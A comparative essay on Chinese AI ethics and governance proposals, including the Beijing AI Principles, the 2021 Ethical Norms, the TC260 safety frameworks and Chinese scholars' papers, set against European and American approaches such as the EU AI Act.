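# Chinese proposals for reducing AI risk in research, governance and consumer use, compared with Western approaches

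## Where the three-stage division comes from

AI ethics is the study of the harms that artificial intelligence can cause and what people should do about them. It became a matter of state policy in China in 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, the plan led to a government-endorsed process of debating and adopting ethical principles. Ministries, companies, universities and expert committees have taken part. They have produced many proposals for mitigation, meaning measures that would make harm from AI less likely or less severe. These proposals can be sorted by the stage at which somebody has to act: research and development, governance, or use.

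*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, Nan Jiang's 2025 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, sorts the Chinese proposals into research, governance and consumer use. In Jiang's summary, Chinese and European scholars share most of their remedies, including legislation, voluntary ethical standards, technical fixes and public education. The Chinese scholars also stress that developers should hold to human-centred values (以人为本, the principle that AI should serve people) and share their work openly. They say that those who govern AI should seek harmony and cooperation and plan for the long term, and that consumers should use it with care. The European scholars add human oversight, in which people supervise a system and can correct or stop it. They also want more research funding and ethical product design, which builds ethical requirements into a product throughout its life cycle.

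Jiang attributes the Chinese list to five Chinese papers and warns that such comparisons are based on limited close reading. Five papers are weak evidence for a claim about a national literature. The list still deserves attention because Chinese policy documents from 2019 onwards include items similar to all five, and one document uses nearly the same headings for them.

### The Beijing AI Principles

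That document is the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released it on 25 May 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the alliance involved firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Neither source lists a ministry among the endorsers.

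The drafters wrote fifteen principles and grouped them by stage. Seven concern research and development:

- "Do Good" and "For Humanity" set the purpose of the work.
- "Be Responsible" covers the duty of developers to weigh the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and to take concrete steps against the bad ones.
- "Control Risks" concerns robustness, reliability and controllability.
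- "Be Ethical" concerns design that makes a system fairer, more transparent and easier to audit.
- "Be Diverse and Inclusive" and "Open and Share" concern who benefits.

Only one of the three principles for use, "Use Wisely and Properly", places a duty on users, so "careful use" is an incomplete summary of this part of the text. The other two principles cover what people are owed. Under "Informed-consent", people affected by a system should understand its impact on their rights and have a way to withdraw their data or leave the service when something unexpected happens. Under "Education and Training", they should get help adapting to AI psychologically, emotionally and technically.

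The remaining five principles fall under governance. "Optimizing Employment" calls for caution in promoting applications that could have very large effects on jobs. Under "Adaptation and Moderation," regulators would revise their rules as AI develops and keep them proportionate so that they do not block proper uses. "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for more detailed guidelines in particular fields. The other two are "Harmony and Cooperation" and "Long-term Planning."

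Governance is an odd member of the set because it continues throughout research and use, which are periods in the life of a system. The drafters also do not seem to have followed the scheme strictly. Their preamble lists long-term planning alongside research, development, use and governance, as if it were a separate heading, but the body of the text includes it as the last of the governance principles.

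### How closely the five emphases match

The table pairs each emphasis in Jiang's summary with the nearest principle in the Beijing text.

| Stage | Emphasis | Beijing principle | Content of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Human-centred values | For Humanity | AI serves humankind's overall interests and conforms to human values, with respect for privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights |
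| Research and development | Open sharing | Open and Share | Open platforms that prevent monopolies over data and platforms, and a wide spread of AI's benefits across regions and industries |
| Governance | Harmony and cooperation | Harmony and Cooperation | Joint governance across disciplines, sectors and borders, to avoid a "malicious AI race" |
| Governance | Long-term planning | Long-term Planning | Continuing research on the risks of advanced AI, including superintelligence, and strategic design to keep AI beneficial |
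| Use | Consumers' careful use | Use Wisely and Properly | Users who can run a system as its designers intended and who understand its effects well enough to avoid misuse |

Harmony (和谐) is a value from Chinese thought that means a balanced order among different parties, which some authors extend to humans, AI and nature. Sources differ on whether "human-centred" refers to individuals, society or humanity as a whole. The Beijing drafters put individual rights and the overall interests of mankind into the same principle without ranking them.

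The link between Jiang's thesis and the Beijing Principles is an inference, because the thesis does not list the Principles among its references, though it does list two national documents, from 2019 and 2021, that cover similar ground. The shared wording makes some link likely. In both texts, "harmony and cooperation" and "long-term planning" appear under governance, and openness and sharing appear under research and development. Careful use is the loosest match, since Jiang writes of consumers while the Beijing text has "users", which could equally mean a hospital or a police force.

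Four of Jiang's five papers appeared in 2017 and 2018, before BAAI had released anything, so only the fifth, from 2021, could have borrowed from the Principles. Perhaps the thesis took the wording from that paper, or perhaps Jiang found it in a source that the thesis does not credit here. Comparing the 2021 paper with the Principles would do much to settle this.

If the Beijing Principles are the ultimate source, the five emphases include only a third of them. Jiang treats ethical product design as a European addition, but "Be Ethical", one of the ten omitted principles, calls for ethical design in almost those words. At least part of the contrast between Chinese and European proposals may therefore come from a summariser's selection.

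### The national texts of 2019 and 2021

Two ministries matter for what followed. The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for national research policy and led the 2017 plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry. It is one of the authors of the national guide to AI standard-setting, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). (CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, translates Chinese policy documents.)

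In March 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists its seven members. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee, and the others included Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing Principles, and one person each from JD.com and Megvii. The committee published its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, just over three weeks after the Beijing Principles were released.

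Despite the shared member, the committee did not adopt the division by stage. The text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), is a plain list of eight principles:

1. harmony and friendliness
2. fairness and justice
3. inclusivity and sharing
4. respect for privacy
5. security and controllability
6. shared responsibility
7. open collaboration
8. agile governance

Most of the five emphases appear on the list. Harmony comes first, and research into the future risks of more advanced AI is part of "agile governance". The principle closest to a division of duties is "shared responsibility". It calls for developers, users and other interested parties to show self-discipline, and for an accountability mechanism to make clear what each of them answers for, but the committee did not say how to divide the responsibility.

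It went further in the Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021. Here the committee defined four kinds of activity and wrote separate norms for each, eighteen in all. The full text in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives this breakdown:

| Activity | What it includes | Number of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Strategy, policy, law, technical standards, resource allocation, supervision | 5 |
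| Research and development | Scientific research, technology and product development | 4 |
| Supply | Production, operation and sale of AI products and services | 4 |
| Use | Purchase, consumption and operation of AI products and services | 5 |

Management corresponds roughly to what the Beijing drafters called governance. The new category is supply. The Beijing text placed informed consent under use and left open who should secure it, but the 2021 Norms make it a supplier's duty. Suppliers must tell people that a product contains AI, state its limits, offer a simple way to stop using the AI mode, and prepare for emergencies and compensation. The norms of use are now all addressed to users, who should learn what a system can do, avoid misuse, refrain from malicious use, report flaws and improve their own skills.

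The five emphases also appear in different places. The committee placed the people-centred principle among six general norms that apply to everyone, so it is no longer specific to developers. Openness is now a management norm. The norms for research and development concern self-discipline, data quality, safety and transparency, and the avoidance of bias. One of the general norms is that AI should always remain under meaningful human control and that people should have the right to suspend a system at any time. This is very close to the human oversight that Jiang lists on the European side.

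In the Norms, "use" includes purchasing and operation as well as consumption, so the same five articles cover a city government that buys a surveillance system and a teenager who uses a chatbot. It helps to distinguish the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, the organisation that puts it into operation, and the user, the person who uses it.

### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

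From 2024 the lead passed to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, consider it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, does much of the administration's technical work on AI. Its full title attaches it to the Standardization Administration of China, but Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the Cyberspace Administration.

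TC260 led the drafting of the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, which came out in September 2024. Its final section, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), divides safety guidelines among four groups, the clearest allocation of duties up to that point. Model developers and service providers have ten each, "users in key areas" have nine, and general users have six. The users in key areas are government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and others whose work affects public safety or health, so they are mostly deployers in the sense above.

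Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to the Cyberspace Administration's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting. Research institutes and companies took part, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. The announcement calls the Framework a technical document of the standards committee. State media are less precise. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits the drafting to "the Chinese government", which makes the Framework sound more like a decree than it is.

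According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 replaced guidelines for each stakeholder with guidelines for each step of the life cycle (research and development, deployment, operation and use). SESEC argues that this leaves fewer gaps and follows the way companies build products. The change probably also makes duties harder to identify. A company could find its own list of duties in version 1.0, but under version 2.0 it has to work out which steps it is responsible for, and several companies may share a step.

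TC260 kept the life-cycle arrangement in version 3.0 of its framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released this version on 14 September 2026, again under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The guidelines in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) run from developing models, through building, deploying and operating applications, to access and use. Governance has its own chapter, as it did in version 1.0, with measures that apply to every step. The official scheme has therefore moved some way from the three stages of 2019, mainly by adding steps between building a model and using it.

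### Which of these documents bind anyone

None of these documents is binding by itself. The preamble to the Beijing Principles describes them as an "initiative". AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, describes the 2019 Governance Principles as "aspirational" in *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the committee specified no enforcement or punishment for the 2021 Norms. The Norms took effect on publication, according to their last article, so AGORA's labeling of them as "proposed" and not yet enacted does not necessarily mean that a binding version is coming. The law firm Haynes Boone describes Framework 1.0 as non-binding guidance, and Sheehan and Singer say the same of 2.0.

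The Frameworks feed into rules that have more force. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by autumn 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with the comparable framework from its own standards institute. However, firms may not obey the standards that take effect. In its introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which covers a national standard in effect since November 2025, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

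China also has binding law on AI. Jiang mistakenly groups the Cyberspace Administration's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI with the "non-mandated" frameworks of 2019 and 2021, but the Interim Measures are a regulation that legally binds companies offering generative AI to the public. Jiang's statement that China had no formal law on AI ethics is now out of date. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 put provisions on AI into a national statute for the first time (Linklaters, 2025). Ethics review, in which a committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, has a legal basis too. The draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) builds on the national law on scientific and technological progress and on existing review rules.

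China's binding AI rules have a different origin from the five emphases. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for these rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on labour as secondary concerns.

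## What Chinese scholars propose and why

Chinese academics who write on AI ethics mostly argue on grounds other than political control. They point out that the technology changes faster than the law and keeps producing surprises after release. Most of them also want the industry to grow, so they look for measures that limit harm without stopping research.

### The five papers behind the summary

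Jiang cites five papers for the Chinese emphases. The legal scholars Wu Handong (吴汉东, 2017) and Ma Changshan (马长山, 2018) wrote two of them, Wu on institutional arrangements and legal regulation for the age of AI, and Ma on the social risks of AI and their regulation by law. Duan Weiwen (段伟文, 2017) wrote about values and ethical adjustment, and Zhao Zhiyun (赵志耘) and colleagues (2021) about ethical risk. Li Xiuquan's *人工智能应用中的安全、隐私和伦理挑战及应对思考* (李修全, 2017) covers security, privacy and ethics together.

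Jiang finds that the group worries about the misuse of algorithms, for example in surveillance, and about AI systems that people can neither predict nor control. These worries differ little from the European ones, which Jiang says include "malicious uses". Jiang also cites the five papers together, without saying which proposed which remedy, so a point emphasized in the summary could come from all five or from only one.

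Li Xiuquan's two-page policy brief in a general science journal makes explicit recommendations and discusses risks to security, privacy and ethics. On security, Li describes attack software that learns to imitate a system's ordinary users so that it can stay inside for as long as possible. Li also worries about opaque models that fail for reasons nobody can explain, and about a future superintelligence that might threaten human survival. On privacy, Li warns that software can combine seemingly unrelated data into a profile of someone's habits and personality. On ethics, Li asks whether a driverless car that cannot brake should hit three pedestrians or swerve into one, and whether a machine is entitled to decide matters in a court or a hospital, however good its judgement becomes.

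The brief ends with six measures. The table assigns each one to a stage and to the nearest emphasis in Jiang's summary.

| Li Xiuquan's measure | Stage | Nearest emphasis in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| More transparent and explainable models | Research and development | None |
| Laws that settle rights, duties and liability in key applications | Governance | None |
| Ethical norms for research and development, including moral risk assessment by designers and manufacturers | Research and development | Human-centred values, loosely |
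| Higher safety standards and certification of products | Between development and use | None |
| A national system of supervision, with penalties, that covers algorithm design, product development, data collection and application | All stages | None |
| Global governance, with common technical and safety standards | Governance | Harmony and cooperation |

Li calls for an open and transparent supervision system but does not propose sharing models or data openly. On long-term planning, Li says only that people should think about superintelligence before it arrives, and none of the six measures follows this up. Li mentions harmony once, in the general aim that AI systems should stay under control and live in harmony with people.

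Li's third measure is for developers to consider society's moral rules during design and build them into the system. This is close to ethical product design, so, like "Be Ethical" in the Beijing Principles, it fits poorly with Jiang's contrast with Europe. Li's paper is also one of Jiang's own five Chinese papers.

Li discusses users' duty in the diagnosis rather than among the six measures. Li cites a foreign chatbot that picked up swearing and racist remarks within 24 hours of going online, and argues that because users shape how such a machine turns out, they should carry a moral and perhaps even a legal responsibility like a guardian's. This goes well beyond "careful use". The example is a poor one, however, because it supports a duty on the developer at least as well, since someone decided to release a chatbot that strangers could retrain.

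The legal scholars start from gaps in existing law. Ma Changshan (2018) argues in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* that people and machines now act together in ways that make it hard to say who caused what. Existing rules do not cover such cases well, and courts have trouble resolving them. Ma's remedies are mainly for governance and include legal mechanisms for controlling risk in advance and regulation through code. Regulation through code would also affect development, because engineers would have to write the rules into the software.

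Other Chinese papers are similarly mixed. *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu, 2021) recommends education reform, ethical norms, technical support, legal regulation and international cooperation, which scholars in almost any country could have proposed. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021), a paper on artificial general intelligence, does divide its measures by stage. During research, it recommends that developers make models explainable and strictly limit the system's basic values. During application, it recommends preventing safety problems that people cause and choosing the system's motives. The measures for both stages are mainly technical and hardly address consumers.

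### Why each party gets its own duties

Li justifies the fifth measure by arguing that AI systems go on learning while people use them, so developers and certifiers cannot remove many of the risks beforehand. This argument explains much of why Chinese authors want action at every stage. The premise fits a self-learning chatbot better than a model whose parameters stay fixed after release, but the conclusion still holds because people also use fixed models in ways that nobody tested.

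The other reason is economic growth. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, describes the official approach as "two hands, both strong", one for development and one for security. Regulation that comes too late lets risks get out of control, and bad regulation stifles innovation. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) presents "full-cycle governance" as the way to have both development and security. Developers would build in security from the earliest research, regulators would apply different degrees of oversight at deployment, and monitoring and emergency response would follow during operation. Because the precautions are spread across these stages, research can go ahead under fairly light rules.

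Legal scholars take a similar position. Zhang Shouwen (2019), in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制*, argues that economic law should encourage the AI industry's good effects and restrict or forbid the bad ones. The tools would include taxation, finance, competition law and consumer protection, and lawmakers would have to balance the interests of businesses and consumers. Yang Jianjun, in *人工智能法*, wants a people-centred law that limits technical and social risks but warns that excessive control could stifle the field's creativity.

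"Both hands" does not settle what to do when the two aims conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a launch by six months. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) argues that lawmakers have been stuck trying to balance efficiency, security and innovation as if each could grow only at the others' expense. Wang would make trust the central aim, arguing that a law that earns trust serves all three. This probably does not remove the conflict, since the six-month test might raise trust while slowing innovation.

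The most concrete proposals about who should do what came from a forum in Beijing in March 2024. The China Development Research Foundation published a record of it, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, proposed a register that ties every robot or software agent to a legal person, either a human being or a company. If one caused harm, investigators could trace it to whoever was responsible. Zhang also proposed labels on AI-generated agents such as digital humans, different levels of supervision for different fields of application, more money for research on the risks of large models, and red lines that developers everywhere would respect.

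Under these proposals, each party should answer for the part it can affect. A developer can change the model, a provider can monitor its use and withdraw it, and a user knows what they are trying to do with it. This is a good argument that would hold in any country, and it limits what anyone can fairly ask of consumers. Zheng Yongnian (2025), in *人工智能时代的社会秩序*, points out that in AI, technical ability and control are highly concentrated, commercial operators hold monopolies, and users are scattered. Zheng worries that people who lean too heavily on AI tools damage their own intelligence, but the remedies rely mainly on others rather than on users' self-restraint: a central role for government, responsibilities for platforms, more online monitoring and intelligence gathering, and education reform.

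### Agile governance

If the risks keep changing, fixed rules will go out of date. Agile governance (敏捷治理) is the idea that regulators should match their tools to the type of risk and revise them often, without waiting for a complete law. Its best-known Chinese advocate is Xue Lan, whose committee included it in China's 2019 national AI principles.

At the 2024 forum, according to the China Development Research Foundation, Xue described five difficulties:

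- AI develops very fast, while every law or regulation has to go through rounds of justification and consultation.
- Companies do not know what the government cares about most, and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring. Sometimes they share the same ignorance.
- Misusing AI is cheap and guarding against misuse is expensive.
- Many international bodies, firms and states want a part in global governance, with overlapping and sometimes contradictory roles.
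- Rivalry between China and the United States gets in the way of cooperation that both need.

Xue proposed five remedies: agile governance, more research on safety, self-regulation inside companies, stronger global governance, and cooperation with the United States. The combination makes sense given the second difficulty. Agile governance needs information from firms, because a regulator that revises its rules every few months without knowing what firms are building will only make mistakes more quickly.

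Xue reportedly added that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might do. This point is less convincing, because taken literally it would be a reason to prevent less. Xue probably meant that defenders have to spend far more than attackers, a familiar problem in computer security and a better argument for choosing priorities.

Other scholars propose more specific measures. *加强人工智能监管与治理*, a 2025 paper on AI regulation, recommends risk-based supervision, a mix of binding law and voluntary norms, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and a system for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would help with Xue's information problem because employees often know about a danger before officials do. In *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究*, Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025) argue that rigid, command-and-control bureaucracy responds too slowly to sudden technical change. They want flexible legislation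 and changes in how government is organised. In *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) propose extending the scope of supervision in phases as the technology advances.

The Chinese government has also adopted this vocabulary. A State Council white paper on national security promises "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

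Agility has drawbacks that its supporters say little about. Rules that change often are hard to comply with and give officials wide discretion. Voluntary norms are quick to revise, but companies can ignore them. Du Yanyong, the editor of a special issue that opens with Xia Yonghong's *人工智能伦理治理范式*, calls ethical governance more flexible and agile than law. The same issue contains a paper by Yang Jin and Du on "ethics washing", when an organisation's ethical commitments are insincere or have no real effect. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, argues more bluntly that ethical constraints and corporate self-government are already failing, and that present methods will largely be unable to stop AI's risks from growing.

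### The scholars' drafts of an AI law

China has no general AI law, but some legal scholars have proposed drafts. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, working on a project about AI ethics review, produced a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second group of scholars has written its own draft. Both are unofficial suggestions to lawmakers.

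Official drafting is at an earlier stage. *中国人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, notes that China has said it will step up research on AI legislation and move ahead with drafting. In May 2026, Wang Yi described the rules as still scattered across separate branches of law, with gaps in some places and duplicated supervision in others. Wang wants a dedicated statute with detailed provisions on trustworthy algorithms, data, actors and governance.

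The present rules show what a general law might add for each party. Zhang and colleagues describe rules that fall most heavily on providers. A company whose generative AI can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. It must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. The national standard for generative AI services lists 31 categories of risk to test for. These requirements count against the claim in Jiang's thesis that China usually deals with AI problems as they arise and rarely intervenes beforehand.

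Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers of the most capable models to adopt frontier safety policies. They argue that most current measures deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and do little about catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. In a frontier safety policy, a developer announces in advance how it will test a model for dangerous capabilities, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and which protective measures would then apply. This places the duty on the developer, who can change the model, and the requirements tighten as the model becomes more capable, without a new law each time. Four of the six authors work at Tsinghua, Tongji or Fudan universities and the other two work in the United States and Britain, so the proposal is partly international.

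Scholars still disagree about the purpose of an AI law. The essay *中国人工智能立法* objects to calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation, which it attributes to anxiety about risk. It bases its argument on the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, whose two characters can stand for intelligence (智) and capability (能). It argues that many AI risks come from a mismatch between the two, so lawmakers should fit a system's intelligence and capability to the task rather than keep adding to lists of dangers.

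Yang Jianjun draws more on foreign law. Yang notes that British police who use facial recognition must obey statutes on freedoms, equality and human rights, and that French operators, public or private, need consent or legal authorisation to process biometric data. Yang argues that Chinese lawmakers should pay close attention to the European Union's strict controls on facial recognition in public places. Such controls would impose duties on the state as a deployer. The Chinese emphases in Jiang's summary do not cover the state in that role.

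### Is the explanation cultural?

Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne think culture matters a good deal, though everything so far can be explained without reference to Chinese culture. According to Jiang, their *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2023) traces Chinese AI guidelines to Confucian ideas of virtuous government and social harmony. The guidelines assume that people trust one another and trust the government to lead well. Chinese drafters can therefore promote good conduct and avoid conflict, combining strict rules with appeals to virtue and "self-discipline". European drafters, influenced by cyberpunk culture, start from users' suspicion of technology companies and direct firm rules at those companies.

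Confucian role ethics would provide the link to the three stages. In that tradition, a person's duties come from their place in relationships, such as parent and child or ruler and subject. Someone raised in it might find it natural to give developers, officials and consumers each a list of duties, and might not think it strange to expect consumers to be virtuous.

Some Chinese scholars connect their proposals to Chinese tradition or culture. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, draw on traditional maxims, including that the Way should govern technique (以道驭术) and that people should follow nature. Sun Yujia, Guo Xueli and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能伦理问题与治理对策综述研究*, propose a governance framework for users, firms and society that they say suits the Chinese cultural setting. These papers are stronger evidence that Chinese authors find the tradition useful than that it produced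 their proposals. Wang and Zhang's practical recommendations are to assess decisions in advance, adjust governance as technology changes and review progress in phases, and a reader could accept all of these without any view on traditional Chinese thought.

Other authors reason differently. Li Xiuquan cites Ray Kurzweil and a European Parliament draft report on robots, and does not appeal to any Chinese philosopher. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, Yuan Wei argues from Marxism that AI's benefits and risks depend on how people use it, which depends on the mode of production. In *人工智能的民生伦理审视* (2021), Li Mi goes further and associates AI's harms to people's livelihoods with capitalism and its benefits with Chinese socialism. Li Mi calls this "Eastern wisdom", but most of the argument is Marxist.

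Chinese authors do not assume that companies deserve trust. Wang Yanyu thinks corporate self-government fails, and Wang Yi describes a crisis of trust over opaque algorithms and misused data. A 2019 commentary on 环球网 (Huanqiu, a Chinese news site) called some firms among the worst abusers of personal data and warned against repeating the internet industry's formula of "develop first, govern later". None of this shows distrust of the government, and trust in the government is the part of Fung and Etienne's claim that matters most for governance.

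*公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析*, a survey of the Chinese public by Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan, measured how sensitive people were to different values in AI. Transparency ranked first, followed by algorithmic fairness, job security and the assignment of responsibility. Sensitivity differed significantly by age and education, but not by sex or occupation. Jiang had associated transparency with European liberalism, so a simple cultural contrast would not predict its first place in a Chinese survey. But without a matching European sample, the survey cannot show whether the two publics differ. It also measured concern about values, which people can have while still trusting the state.

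National interests explain several of the proposals at least as well as philosophy does. *加强人工智能监管与治理* states that Chinese regulation should help the country take the lead in global AI rule-making, as well as keep the domestic industry safe. Liu Lu and colleagues want China to take part in international rules partly to create good conditions for its AI industry abroad. A country with these aims would find international cooperation attractive whatever its philosophy.

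Many of these scholars also work close to the government, which helps explain their proposals. The science ministry funded Li Xiuquan's research through a project to draft a national AI plan. Ma Changshan's 2018 article on legal change was part of a state-funded programme for interpreting the Communist Party's 19th congress, under a project whose title contains the slogan "build, govern and share together" (共建共治共享). Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu use the same slogan as their guiding theory, so when Chinese academics write about "sharing" in AI, they may well be drawing directly on a party document. Tan also lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI, in a talk translated in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

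Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, offers some evidence of how strongly national policy influences what scholars study. Chinese criminal-law research on AI grew rapidly from 2017, and Liu suggests that the policy signal from that year's national plan may have caused this. Liu thinks much of the wider legal literature is an academic bubble, full of false problems and arbitrary combinations of "AI plus law". Confucian culture long predates 2017, so it cannot explain the timing of the boom, though it could still have influenced what people wrote during it.

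Limits on criticism are harder to measure, partly because some criticism is never published. Drawing on work by Qiao-Franco and Zhu, Jiang reports that the government can decide who belongs to China's AI ethics community, particularly in large strategic programmes. Academics supply expertise but do not make the final decisions, and the public is largely absent. This gives scholars good reason to write about the duties of firms and consumers and to say less about the police. Liu Lu and colleagues ask for "relatively ample" room for public speech so that everyone with a stake can discuss AI safety, which implies that they think such room is lacking. Yang's treatment of facial recognition suggests that scholars can still discuss the state's own conduct, at least when the examples are foreign.

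This is a serious problem for the cultural explanation, because a scholar who trusts the government and one who thinks it unwise to criticise it will both write about harmony and self-discipline. Comparisons outside mainland China could help separate the two explanations. South Korea and Taiwan share much of the Confucian heritage but have competitive elections and a freer press. If scholars there also divide duties by role and ask as much of consumers, Fung and Etienne's account would have much stronger support. If they write more like Europeans, institutions would be the better explanation. Comparing what the same Chinese authors publish at home and abroad would also help.

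## What European and American approaches propose and why

Jiang compares China only with the European Union, and a comparison with the United States would look very different. In *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) describe the EU and the US as having different visions of a good society with AI, and argue that both, especially the US, need to improve to get ethical results. European lawmakers put legal duties on companies before a product is released. American federal policy has relied more on voluntary standards, companies' own commitments and lawsuits.

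### The European case

European proposals start from individual rights and distrust of those in power. Every EU policy must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers privacy, equality, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and Jiang considers this legal commitment a crucial reason for the emphasis on rights. Jiang also describes a European tradition in which nobody with power over others, whether a government or a technology company, deserves trust without oversight.

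The argument for acting before harm occurs is strong where rights are at stake. Suppose a recruitment program marks down applicants over fifty. The people it rejects will probably never learn why, so they would find it hard to complain, and compensation years later would not give them the job. The company that built the program can test it for this fault, and the employer can have somebody check its rankings. It makes sense to put the duties on the company and the employer and to ask very little of the applicant.

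The measures Jiang lists as European additions follow from this. Ethical product design makes developers look for faults before release. Human oversight lets someone overrule the program if the developers missed a fault. Research funding is supposed to give policymakers evidence about which precautions work.

### How the EU's AI Act works

Most regulators that wanted to limit AI's risks issued ethics guidelines or recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU first amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side.

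The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it partly exempts open-source systems. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The national security exclusion is a large gap in a law founded on distrust of power, but the EU's constitutional rules leave national security to its member states.

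The next step is to find the system's risk class. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody has to calculate this for each system. The class depends mainly on what the system is for:

- Banned practices include some kinds of social scoring, most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet.
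- High-risk systems are either products (or safety components of products) that already need outside certification, or systems for listed uses such as recruitment.
- Some other systems, such as chatbots and image generators, mainly carry duties of transparency.
- Most remaining systems face hardly any duties under the Act.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to Houthoff's *AI Act*, the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

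The Act restricts the state's use of live facial recognition. Police may use it in public places only to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. They need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours, but if the application fails they must stop and delete the data. Yang Jianjun wants Chinese lawmakers to study these controls.

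Duties then depend on a company's role. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider must also register the system and correct faults that appear later (Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the list). Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's AI literacy, though the 2026 amendments weakened this duty. Someone who uses AI privately does not count as a deployer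 and has none of these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

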